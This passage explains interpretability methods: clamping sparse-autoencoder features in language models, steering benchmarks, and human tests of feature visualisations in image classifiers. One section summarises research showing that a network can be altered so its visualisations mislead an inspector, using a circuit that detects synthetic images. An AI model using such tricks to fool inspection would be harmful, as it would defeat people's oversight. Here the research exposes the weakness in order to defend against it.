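In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processed text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and kept a running summary in 4,096 units. Its only task was to predict the next byte.

To find out what the summary contained, they trained simple classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from the 4,096 values, with a penalty that favours using few of them. They then compared how much each unit contributed and found one that tracked sentiment. Its values fell into two distinct groups on film reviews from the website IMDB. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units.

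They then generated reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1 at every step. One review generated at 1 began "Best hammock ever!", while one generated at −1 described a blank package as "a waste of time and money". All the reviews generated at −1 contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

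The imbalance also makes the negative reviews better evidence than the positive ones. If we count only five-star and one-star reviews, a network that reproduces the training proportions would write favourable reviews at least 83% of the time with nothing clamped. Fixing the unit at −1 can therefore change the sentiment much more than fixing it at 1. The researchers did not print unclamped reviews for comparison or count how many samples had the intended sentiment. The samples cover products from trousers to replacement cords, so the rest of the network evidently determines the subject of each review.

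### Clamping a feature

Few units in language models are as easy to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a unit in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Because units like this are hard to interpret, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

As in the image generators, the SAE approximates the activations x, here at one token, by a sum of learned vectors dᵢ. The coefficient of feature i is

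fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and the sum is

SAE(x) = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector eᵢ and the constant bᵢ determine when the feature is active. Training minimises the squared difference between x and SAE(x), plus a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. Neither term depends on how the language model uses the activations afterwards.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, explain how to clamp a feature at a value c. They write x as SAE(x) plus an error, replace fᵢ(x) with c inside SAE(x), and leave the error as it was. Everything except the clamped feature cancels out, so the altered activation is

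x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

If c is 8 and the feature is inactive at some token, the clamp adds 8dᵢ there. If the feature already has a coefficient of 3, the clamp adds 5dᵢ. We can also make c negative, although the SAE never gives a negative coefficient. The clamp then pushes the activations in the opposite direction to the feature.

### Pinned features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They decomposed 512 of its units into 4,096 features. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5.

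To test whether the feature also produces Arabic script, they used what they call pinned feature sampling. They prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, because even a weak model has an expected continuation for this sequence. They then set the feature to its highest observed value and sampled again. They report that text generated with pinned features matches their interpretations of those features.

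The evidence from clamping is independent of the activating texts, because the SAE was trained without any information about the model's output. A feature could have reflected a pattern in the training text that the model never uses, in which case clamping it would not have changed the output.

In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the next token is almost linear, so the researchers could also calculate which tokens each feature promotes. They asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to describe each feature from the texts that activate it, then use the description to judge whether the feature would promote a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for single units and 50% for guessing. So in this model, a feature's inputs predicted its output moderately well. In a deeper model, later layers can use a feature in ways that we could not guess from its inputs.

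### Clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model.

In one experiment, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when a feature that is most active on mentions of the bridge was clamped at 10 times its maximum observed value. When a feature for transport infrastructure was clamped at 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer where it otherwise would not have.

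These values are far above the feature's normal range. Templeton and colleagues generally had to go outside this range to get interesting results, and they usually tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, whereas the clamp raises only one. In the three-pixel RBM, clamping unit A also made unit B more likely to come on. But in a language model, the other features at that layer and token keep their values, so the clamped feature may need a larger value to compensate.

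A second possible reason is that large SAEs split a concept among many features. The smallest of the three SAEs had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Clamping one of the eleven strengthens only a small part of the model's representation of the city.

The most detailed example is a feature that responds to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers clamped it at a high value on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it at a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the error. In another version of that prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly, though the researchers say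 this result depends on the details of the prompt. The opposite effects of the two clamps are good evidence that the feature represents code errors, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to make it correct a program.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* presents selected examples and does not report how often clamping failed. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature only at very high activations. Anthropic's own automatic ratings score the median text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues answer a similar point by noting that the strongest activations affect the model most, and that very weak ones probably mean little. Even so, a clamp at 10 times the maximum tests values that the feature never reaches by itself. We would have to clamp the feature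 within its normal range to learn what it does on ordinary text, and the effect there may be too small to see.

### Do the activating texts predict the effect?

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested this on thousands of features in four language models. They compared three ways to obtain a short description of a feature. In each, a language model wrote the description from one of these kinds of evidence:

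- the texts that activate the feature most
- the tokens that the feature's vector promotes when multiplied directly by the model's output weights
- the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is clamped on 32 random pieces of text

They tested every description in two ways. In the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five.

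In the output test, the researchers clamped the feature at four values for each of three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and generated up to 25 tokens each time. They did the same for two other features chosen at random. The judge was again a language model. It was given the description and the three sets of 12 texts, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

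Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and the other two kinds did better on the output test. For one group of features in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time when based on activating texts, 57% when based on promoted tokens and 55% when based on clamping. Combining different kinds of evidence raised the best result to about 66%.

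Even the best of these pass rates overstates how often the judge recognised the right set, because the judge can also pass by guessing. If it guessed whenever it did not recognise the set, a pass rate of 49% means that it recognised the set for only about 24% of the features, and a rate of 66% means that it did so for about 49%. However, the test may be too strict, because two of the four clamped values were negative. Half the texts were therefore generated with the feature below zero, a value it never takes naturally, and a correct description of its normal effect might not match them.

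The researchers also compared descriptions by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases, the description from activating texts was similar to the one from promoted tokens. In 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a more general concept, and in another 23% the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. One feature is active on sentences about competition in business and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the clamped texts would probably call it a war feature.

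Output evidence also helps with features that seem never to activate, which made up to 29% of the features in some of the SAEs. Such a feature has no activating texts to inspect, but we can still clamp it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the promoted and changed tokens to write new prompts, which activated 62% of these features in one part of the model and 9% in another.

### Features that detect and features that produce

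Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in two Gemma-2 models. Like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, they first calculated which tokens each feature's vector promotes, and kept the top 20. A feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the prompt "In my experience,", turned the feature up strongly, and measured the next-token probability of the most likely token on the list. This is clamped sampling reduced to one token, with the probability computed directly, which removes the sampling noise.

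They scored 100 random features in each layer. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and few features in any layer scored high on both. A feature with a low output score can still have an effect. It might change the tone or structure of a text without promoting any particular words, which this score would miss.

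To test whether the output score identifies useful features, the researchers generated texts of up to 20 tokens from 50 prompts and counted how many tokens came from the feature's list. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random instead did not significantly change the average. The higher average for high-scoring features is partly a result of the test's design, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

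A test with outside criteria is available from research on steering, where the aim is to make a model write about a chosen concept. Templeton and colleagues had compared seven features with directions computed from a few example texts, and only two of the directions worked as well as the feature. But they had chosen features that were already known to work. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods more systematically and found that SAE features did worse than simple alternatives. Arad and colleagues repeated the test with features selected by output score. These are the scores for two layers of Gemma-2 9B, where higher is better:

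| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no selection (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's figures, but their own unselected features already scored higher than AxBench's. Compared with their own unselected features, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. The rest of the reported improvement must come from other differences between the two experiments.

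Two studies from 2026 also conclude that the choice of feature matters. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's score on AxBench after using labelled data to select and name the features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best for producing it. The paper suggests adding features with similar vectors, since an SAE may have divided the concept among them.

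Steering benchmarks start from a concept and check whether a feature produces it, so a low score is ambiguous for someone who wants to interpret the feature. If the feature was named from the texts that activate it and the clamped model writes about something else, the feature fails the benchmark, but we have still learned what it does.

### How strong should the clamp be?

A clamp that is too weak leaves the text unchanged, and one that is too strong makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense. Arad and colleagues show both cases for a feature that promotes the word "hair", using a prompt that begins "She saw". At a low setting, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, exactly as it did for an unrelated feature. At the best setting, it wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high setting, it wrote only the word "hair" repeatedly.

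This can happen quickly. Suppose a word normally has a 0.1% chance of being the next token, and each increase of 1 in the clamp value multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. With the clamp at 2, the chance is 0.7%, and a text of 25 tokens will probably not contain the word. At 5, the chance is 13%, and we would expect the word about three times. At 10, the chance is 96%, and the text consists almost entirely of that word. Real models are less regular, partly because each occurrence of a word changes the chance that it will appear again.

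The right value also differs between features, so a fixed multiple of the maximum will be too weak for some and too strong for others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead adjusted the value for each feature until the next-token probabilities changed by a fixed amount. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the prompts, with targets of 0.25 and 0.5. Measured from the clamped distribution, raising one word's probability from 0.1% to 13% is a change of about 0.5. They also tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features and got similar test results, but the texts were more garbled.

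Arad and colleagues chose the setting that gave the most words from the feature's list relative to the text's perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so garbled text usually has high perplexity. Perplexity is less reliable for detecting repetition, because after "hair hair hair" the next "hair" is easy to predict. So they also excluded settings at which texts contained an average of more than three words from the list.

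### Telling a feature's meaning from damage

Repetition by itself shows only that the clamp was too strong, and the repeated word can be misleading. Another feature that Arad and colleagues tested is active on the word "primary". Clamping it at a medium setting had no clear effect, but at a high setting the model repeated "school". The feature represents the word "primary", and "school" is the model's prediction of what comes next, but a reader who saw only the repeated text would probably call it a school feature.

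Increasing the clamp gradually can help avoid this mistake. If a theme appears while the sentences are still coherent and gets stronger with the clamp, it probably reflects what the feature does. If nothing changes until the text breaks down, as with "primary", the texts that activate the feature are a better guide to its role.

We also need unclamped texts from the same prompts, and texts with other features clamped. We need the second comparison because a model pushed far outside its normal range may produce similar nonsense whichever feature we clamp. Clamping the other features should change the next-token probabilities by the same amount, as in the output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, so that damage is about equally likely in every set. If a judge who doesn't know which set is which can match the description to the right set, damage alone can't explain the match.

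A theme can also persist because the model is continuing its own text. Once it has mentioned a bridge, it may keep writing about bridges even without the clamp. To separate this effect from the clamp's, we can look at the probabilities of the first new token, before the model has written anything, or release the clamp after a few words and see whether the theme continues. If it does, the later mentions of bridges are weak evidence about the feature.

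## Which kind of visualisation best tells people what a unit does?

People predict a unit's behaviour best after seeing real photographs that strongly activate it. Three studies of image classifiers compared such photographs with images made by activation maximisation. In two studies, people made clearly more correct predictions with the photographs, and in the third, the two kinds of image worked about equally well. These studies provide the objective measure that Erhan and colleagues lacked in 2009, when they compared pictures by eye. None of the three tested sampled or clamped images. A good score in the usual test also doesn't prove that someone understands what the unit detects.

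### Predicting which image activates a unit

A visualisation is useful if people predict a unit's behaviour better with it than without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on interpreting AI systems, expresses this as a formula:

usefulness = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The second term is necessary because people can often guess well without any explanation.

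*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to hidden units of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly, nine that activate it weakly, and two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant chose the new photograph that seemed more likely to activate the unit, and then learned which was correct.

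In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time when the example images were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs. Without examples they scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so both kinds of image helped. People also gave correct answers almost four seconds faster with photographs, and with more confidence.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of examples. With a single strongly activating image and no weak ones, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 72% and 91%. Extra examples helped much more when they were photographs, probably because photographs of the same feature differ in most other respects, which makes it easier to rule out wrong guesses. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy also changed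 little when the researchers chose units that looked easy to interpret instead of picking them at random.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the images to be judged are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units respond to natural images. This is reasonable, but the test still doesn't show whether people have identified the right feature. Suppose a unit detects grass, and the photographs that activate it most show dogs on grass. Someone who concludes that it detects dogs will still choose a new photograph of a dog on grass over one of a car.

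### Hiding part of the image

Activation maximisation should have an advantage when several features usually occur together. Nearly all photographs that activate a dog-eye detector show whole faces, whereas an optimised image could show only the eyes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people benefit from this.

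They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and covered part of it with a 90-by-90-pixel square. They made two versions, one with the square placed where it left the unit most active and one with it placed where it left the unit least active. Participants saw both versions and had to choose the one that activates the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit detects eyes should choose the version in which the eyes are visible.

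The researchers recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions. People who saw no example images were right 60% of the time, and those who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time. The other three groups saw photographs, photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. These groups were right 66% or 67% of the time. Only the group without examples differed significantly from the others.

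Seven points is a small gain. Always choosing the version that hides less of the main object is right 63% of the time and requires no knowledge of the unit. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better. Some trials were hard because the two squares changed the unit's activation by similar amounts, and people tended to score higher when the difference was larger.

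Blurring the photographs directed people to the part that mattered, but the blurred photographs helped no more than ordinary ones. So many units may respond to something that people find hard to recognise even when they are looking at it, and distracting objects may not be the main difficulty with photographs.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

Both studies used a single, fairly old network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-image test on nine classifiers. The largest had 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

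With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and no newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network. They helped more with a classifier trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input than with the ordinary version of the same network, but photographs were still far more helpful.

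The most important result came from a harder version of the test on two of the networks. The researchers took the two new photographs from less extreme levels of a unit's range, starting with the 99th percentile. An image at this level still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. Yet accuracy with synthetic images fell close to 50%, and accuracy with photographs also fell sharply. Images made to maximise a unit's activation were therefore almost no help to people in judging its slightly less extreme responses.

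The harder test might be unfair if a unit responds most strongly to one kind of image and more weakly to another. The researchers checked how often each level of activation occurs and found a single smooth peak, with no separate group of images at the highest levels. But a smooth distribution can still contain several kinds of image. The face detector that Nguyen and colleagues studied, for example, also responded to houses with eye-like windows, and such images might be more common at moderate levels.

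### Guessing by elimination

The two-image test has a flaw that affects comparisons between networks. Participants also see images that activate the unit weakly, so they can sometimes find the answer by elimination. If the weak examples show boats and one of the new photographs shows a boat, the other is probably correct, whatever the unit detects.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should reveal almost nothing about its feature. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a transformer that processes images. In the 2023 study, people were right 83% and 80% of the time for these networks. If we subtract each network's baseline from its 2023 score, ViT-B/32 scores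 higher.

Elimination doesn't explain why photographs did better than synthetic images, because photographs also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that offer no wrong answer to eliminate. In one, participants look at a new photograph and click where they think the feature occurs. A map of the feature's activity gives the correct regions. Let p be the share of pixels whose activity is no higher than at the clicked pixel, and m the corresponding share for the map's average activity. The score is

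0.5 × p/m if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

so a click on a spot with average activity scores 0.5. If m is 0.7, for example, a click with p = 0.85 scores 0.75. In the other test, participants describe the feature in their own words. The researchers then measure how well the descriptions fit the images and how well people agree with one another.

The researchers tested features from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and analysed answers from 377 people. Median scores for clicking ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to interpret. But participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs and maps of the feature's activity all at once, so we can't tell which helped them.

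People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, although it had the lowest clicking score. This is a reason for caution about many results on sampling and clamping, which rest on researchers' impressions of the images.

### Automated versions of the test

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures. In their own first attempts, neither how concentrated a unit's activity was within an image nor how rarely the unit was active reliably predicted how well people understood it.

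Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the test in 2024. Colin and colleagues report that the automated version replaced the human judgement with a measure of how similar two images look to people, and that its results correlated with those of human participants. The differences between networks came mainly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret. A program can test far more units, but it has the same weakness as the original test, because it could score well on a grass detector by matching dogs with dogs.

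Other automatic measures rate the example images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures of how clearly a set of examples shares a theme and whether it contains several distinct themes, and compares these measures with human perception in user studies. A clear theme makes the examples easy to describe, but the unit may be detecting something else that appears alongside it.

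### Newer synthetic images

The synthetic images in the three comparisons came from a method published in 2017, so newer methods might do better. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called MACO, developed for large classifiers. MACO holds the strength of each spatial frequency at its average across natural images and adjusts only the phases, which determine how the frequencies line up. Fixing the strengths prevents the method from filling the image with fine noise. It can still create shapes by adjusting the phases, because people recognise objects mainly from these.

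Fel and colleagues left methods that use learned image models out of their comparison. Such methods would inevitably score well on realism, and it is hard to separate the classifier's contribution from the image model's.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO with 174 people, based on the task of hiding part of an image. The test had four conditions, including a control group that saw no visualisation. The visualisation people saw significantly affected how often they were right. However, the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a named category. A picture that makes the category recognisable is probably enough to help with such a unit, but may not be enough for a hidden unit.

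Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match the distribution of activations in real images instead of maximising activation. For a hidden unit, they collect real image patches that activate it strongly and record how the activations in several earlier layers are distributed. They then adjust a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. Each activation is weighted by its estimated relevance to the unit, so grass, for instance, has little influence on the picture for a beak detector. The result should show what is typical of strongly activating images, so the method is closer in spirit to sampling than to activation maximisation.

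In one study, 58 participants rated VITAL's images much higher than MACO's. Their own descriptions of pictures of categories were also closer to the correct names when the pictures came from VITAL. In a separate check on ResNet-50, the image-and-text network CLIP recognised the category in 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs.

For hidden units, though, the participants rated how well each picture matched real images that activate the unit. VITAL builds its pictures to match the statistics of such images, so the comparison favours it. A high rating shows that the picture is a good substitute for the real images. We would need to compare the two in a prediction test to find out whether the picture is better.

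### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. They showed that one can change what activation maximisation displays for a unit while barely changing the unit's response to natural images.

Their first method adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Let F be the activation of a unit that detects feathers and D that of a unit that detects doughnuts. A small extra classifier outputs E = 1 if the input is a natural image and E = 0 if it is a synthetic visualisation. The new unit A computes

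A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but someone who visualises it sees a doughnut. The extra classifier has an easy task because the search starts from noise and its images never look like photographs. It was right 99.5% of the time.

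Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to swap the visualisations of an entire layer, and a variant of it to make the visualisations of units show the *Mona Lisa*. The swap reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their second method needs no extra classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that turn on only above the normal range and control the search from there. With these added, all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

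Few people would have reason to alter a network like this, though a company might do so to hide something from an inspector. So Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. They visualised its output units, fed the images into the network, and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is that between photographs of different categories. The visualisations scored around 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity increased only in the last third.

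Low similarity in the early layers could be harmless, since an optimised image may have unusual colours or textures and still show the right object. It is harder to dismiss in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images don't explain how the network processes photographs. They tested only one visualisation method, but they recommend the same check for any new one. Failing the check is a reason to doubt a method, although passing it would not prove the method reliable.

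### What the maximum can't reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that we can conclude little from a function's extremes. Suppose we know a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, and we want to predict its activation for some other image. If we always guess halfway between the two values, our error is at most half the unit's range. No method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation never falls when a pixel gets brighter. We can't even guarantee to tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

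For example, a unit with a single input x between 0 and 1 might have the activation x, x¹⁰⁰ or 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰. All three functions rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so their extremes are identical. But at x = 0.5, the first is 0.5, the second almost 0 and the third almost 1.

The problem remains even for a unit that adds up weighted pixels. If pixels range from 0 to 1, units with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both most active when both pixels are fully on and least active when both are off. Yet when only the first pixel is fully on, one unit has an activation of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Erhan and colleagues fixed the image's norm instead of limiting each pixel, which makes the best input proportional to the weights and so distinguishes the two units. Units in deep layers are not simple weighted sums of pixels, so a fixed norm doesn't solve the problem for them.

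The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and trained networks may be far from that case. People who saw synthetic images were, after all, right 82% of the time in the first study. But accuracy fell steeply for less extreme photographs, as we would expect if knowing a unit's maximum reveals little about the rest of its range.

### Would sampling avoid the problem?

The theorem doesn't apply to sampling, because sampling uses more than the extremes. Suppose that each of the same three functions gives the probability that a unit is on at a given x, and that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Maximisation can't tell these three units apart, but sampling can. If we sample x with the unit clamped on, the mean is 0.67 for the first function, 0.99 for the second and 0.50 for the third.

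With real images, a few hundred samples are far too few to work out a unit's whole response by Bayes' rule. They can still show which patterns are common when the unit is on, including patterns that activate it only moderately, which maximisation misses.

Sampling might also expose an altered network, depending on which images the sampler visits. Dai and colleagues sampled from a classifier with noise as the reference distribution. The circuit's extra classifier would probably identify such images as artificial, and the sampler would then produce doughnuts. Using a learned model of photographs might avoid this detection, but someone who knew about the method could train the extra classifier on that model's output too. Selecting real photographs would reveal the feathers in this case, although Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate real examples too.

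The second alteration is easier to avoid, because units that activate only above the normal range have no effect if the sampler stays within it. A clamp at ten times a feature's maximum could activate parts of a network that play no role in its ordinary behaviour, whether or not anyone put them there deliberately.

An RBM leaves less room for such tricks, because the same weights turn a hidden unit on and determine what it generates. But in a DBN's lower layers, the upward and downward connections can differ, so a clamped sample might show a pattern that would not activate the unit if it were passed back up through the network. We could test for this by passing the samples back up and comparing the activations they produce with those from real images, as Geirhos and colleagues did for optimised images.

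### What the results imply for clamped samples

None of these human studies tested sampled or clamped images, so they don't show how well such images would do. The results for activation maximisation don't apply to samples, because a sample shows something typical rather than an extreme. The results for photographs are a better guide, at least when the samples come from a good model of photographs. Such samples should resemble the photographs that activate the unit, so people would probably do well with them in the two-image test.

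However, that would be weak evidence for clamping, because samples that contain everything that normally accompanies a feature help people recognise similar photographs whether or not the unit responds to those extra details. The test with hidden patches is a better test of whether people can separate the feature from what accompanies it. Photographs had no advantage there, and there is little reason to expect samples with the same correlations to do better. Samples might be more useful for predicting moderate activations, where optimised images failed, but this is untested.

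Clamped samples would be worth the extra computation only if they helped people understand a unit better than real photographs, which are much easier to obtain. Samples from the same model with nothing clamped would be a useful second comparison, because people might learn something about the unit's likely inputs from those alone.

Clamping a unit in an image generator needs a different test, because it shows what the unit produces rather than what activates it. Participants could see a few images with and without the clamp, then predict how the clamp will change a new image. Tests of feature descriptions in language models already similarly distinguish between what activates a feature and how the feature affects the text.

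The four methods therefore answer somewhat different questions about a unit:

| Method | What it needs | What it shows | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating real examples | A large collection of images, each passed through the network once | Real images at the top of the unit's range | We mistake something that accompanies the feature for the feature itself |
| Activation maximisation | Gradients through the network and some limit on the image | One or a few patterns that activate the unit extremely strongly | The pattern is unlike any natural image and a poor guide to moderate responses |
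| Sampling conditioned on a unit | A generative model, or a classifier combined with a reference distribution, and a sampler that mixes well | The variety of images that are typical when the unit is active | Other units or the image model supply part of what we see, or a stuck chain leaves out whole patterns |
| Intervention in a generator | A generator that we can run on the same random input with and without the clamp | What changes in an image when we change only the unit | Later layers add to the change or cancel it, or an extreme value distorts the image |
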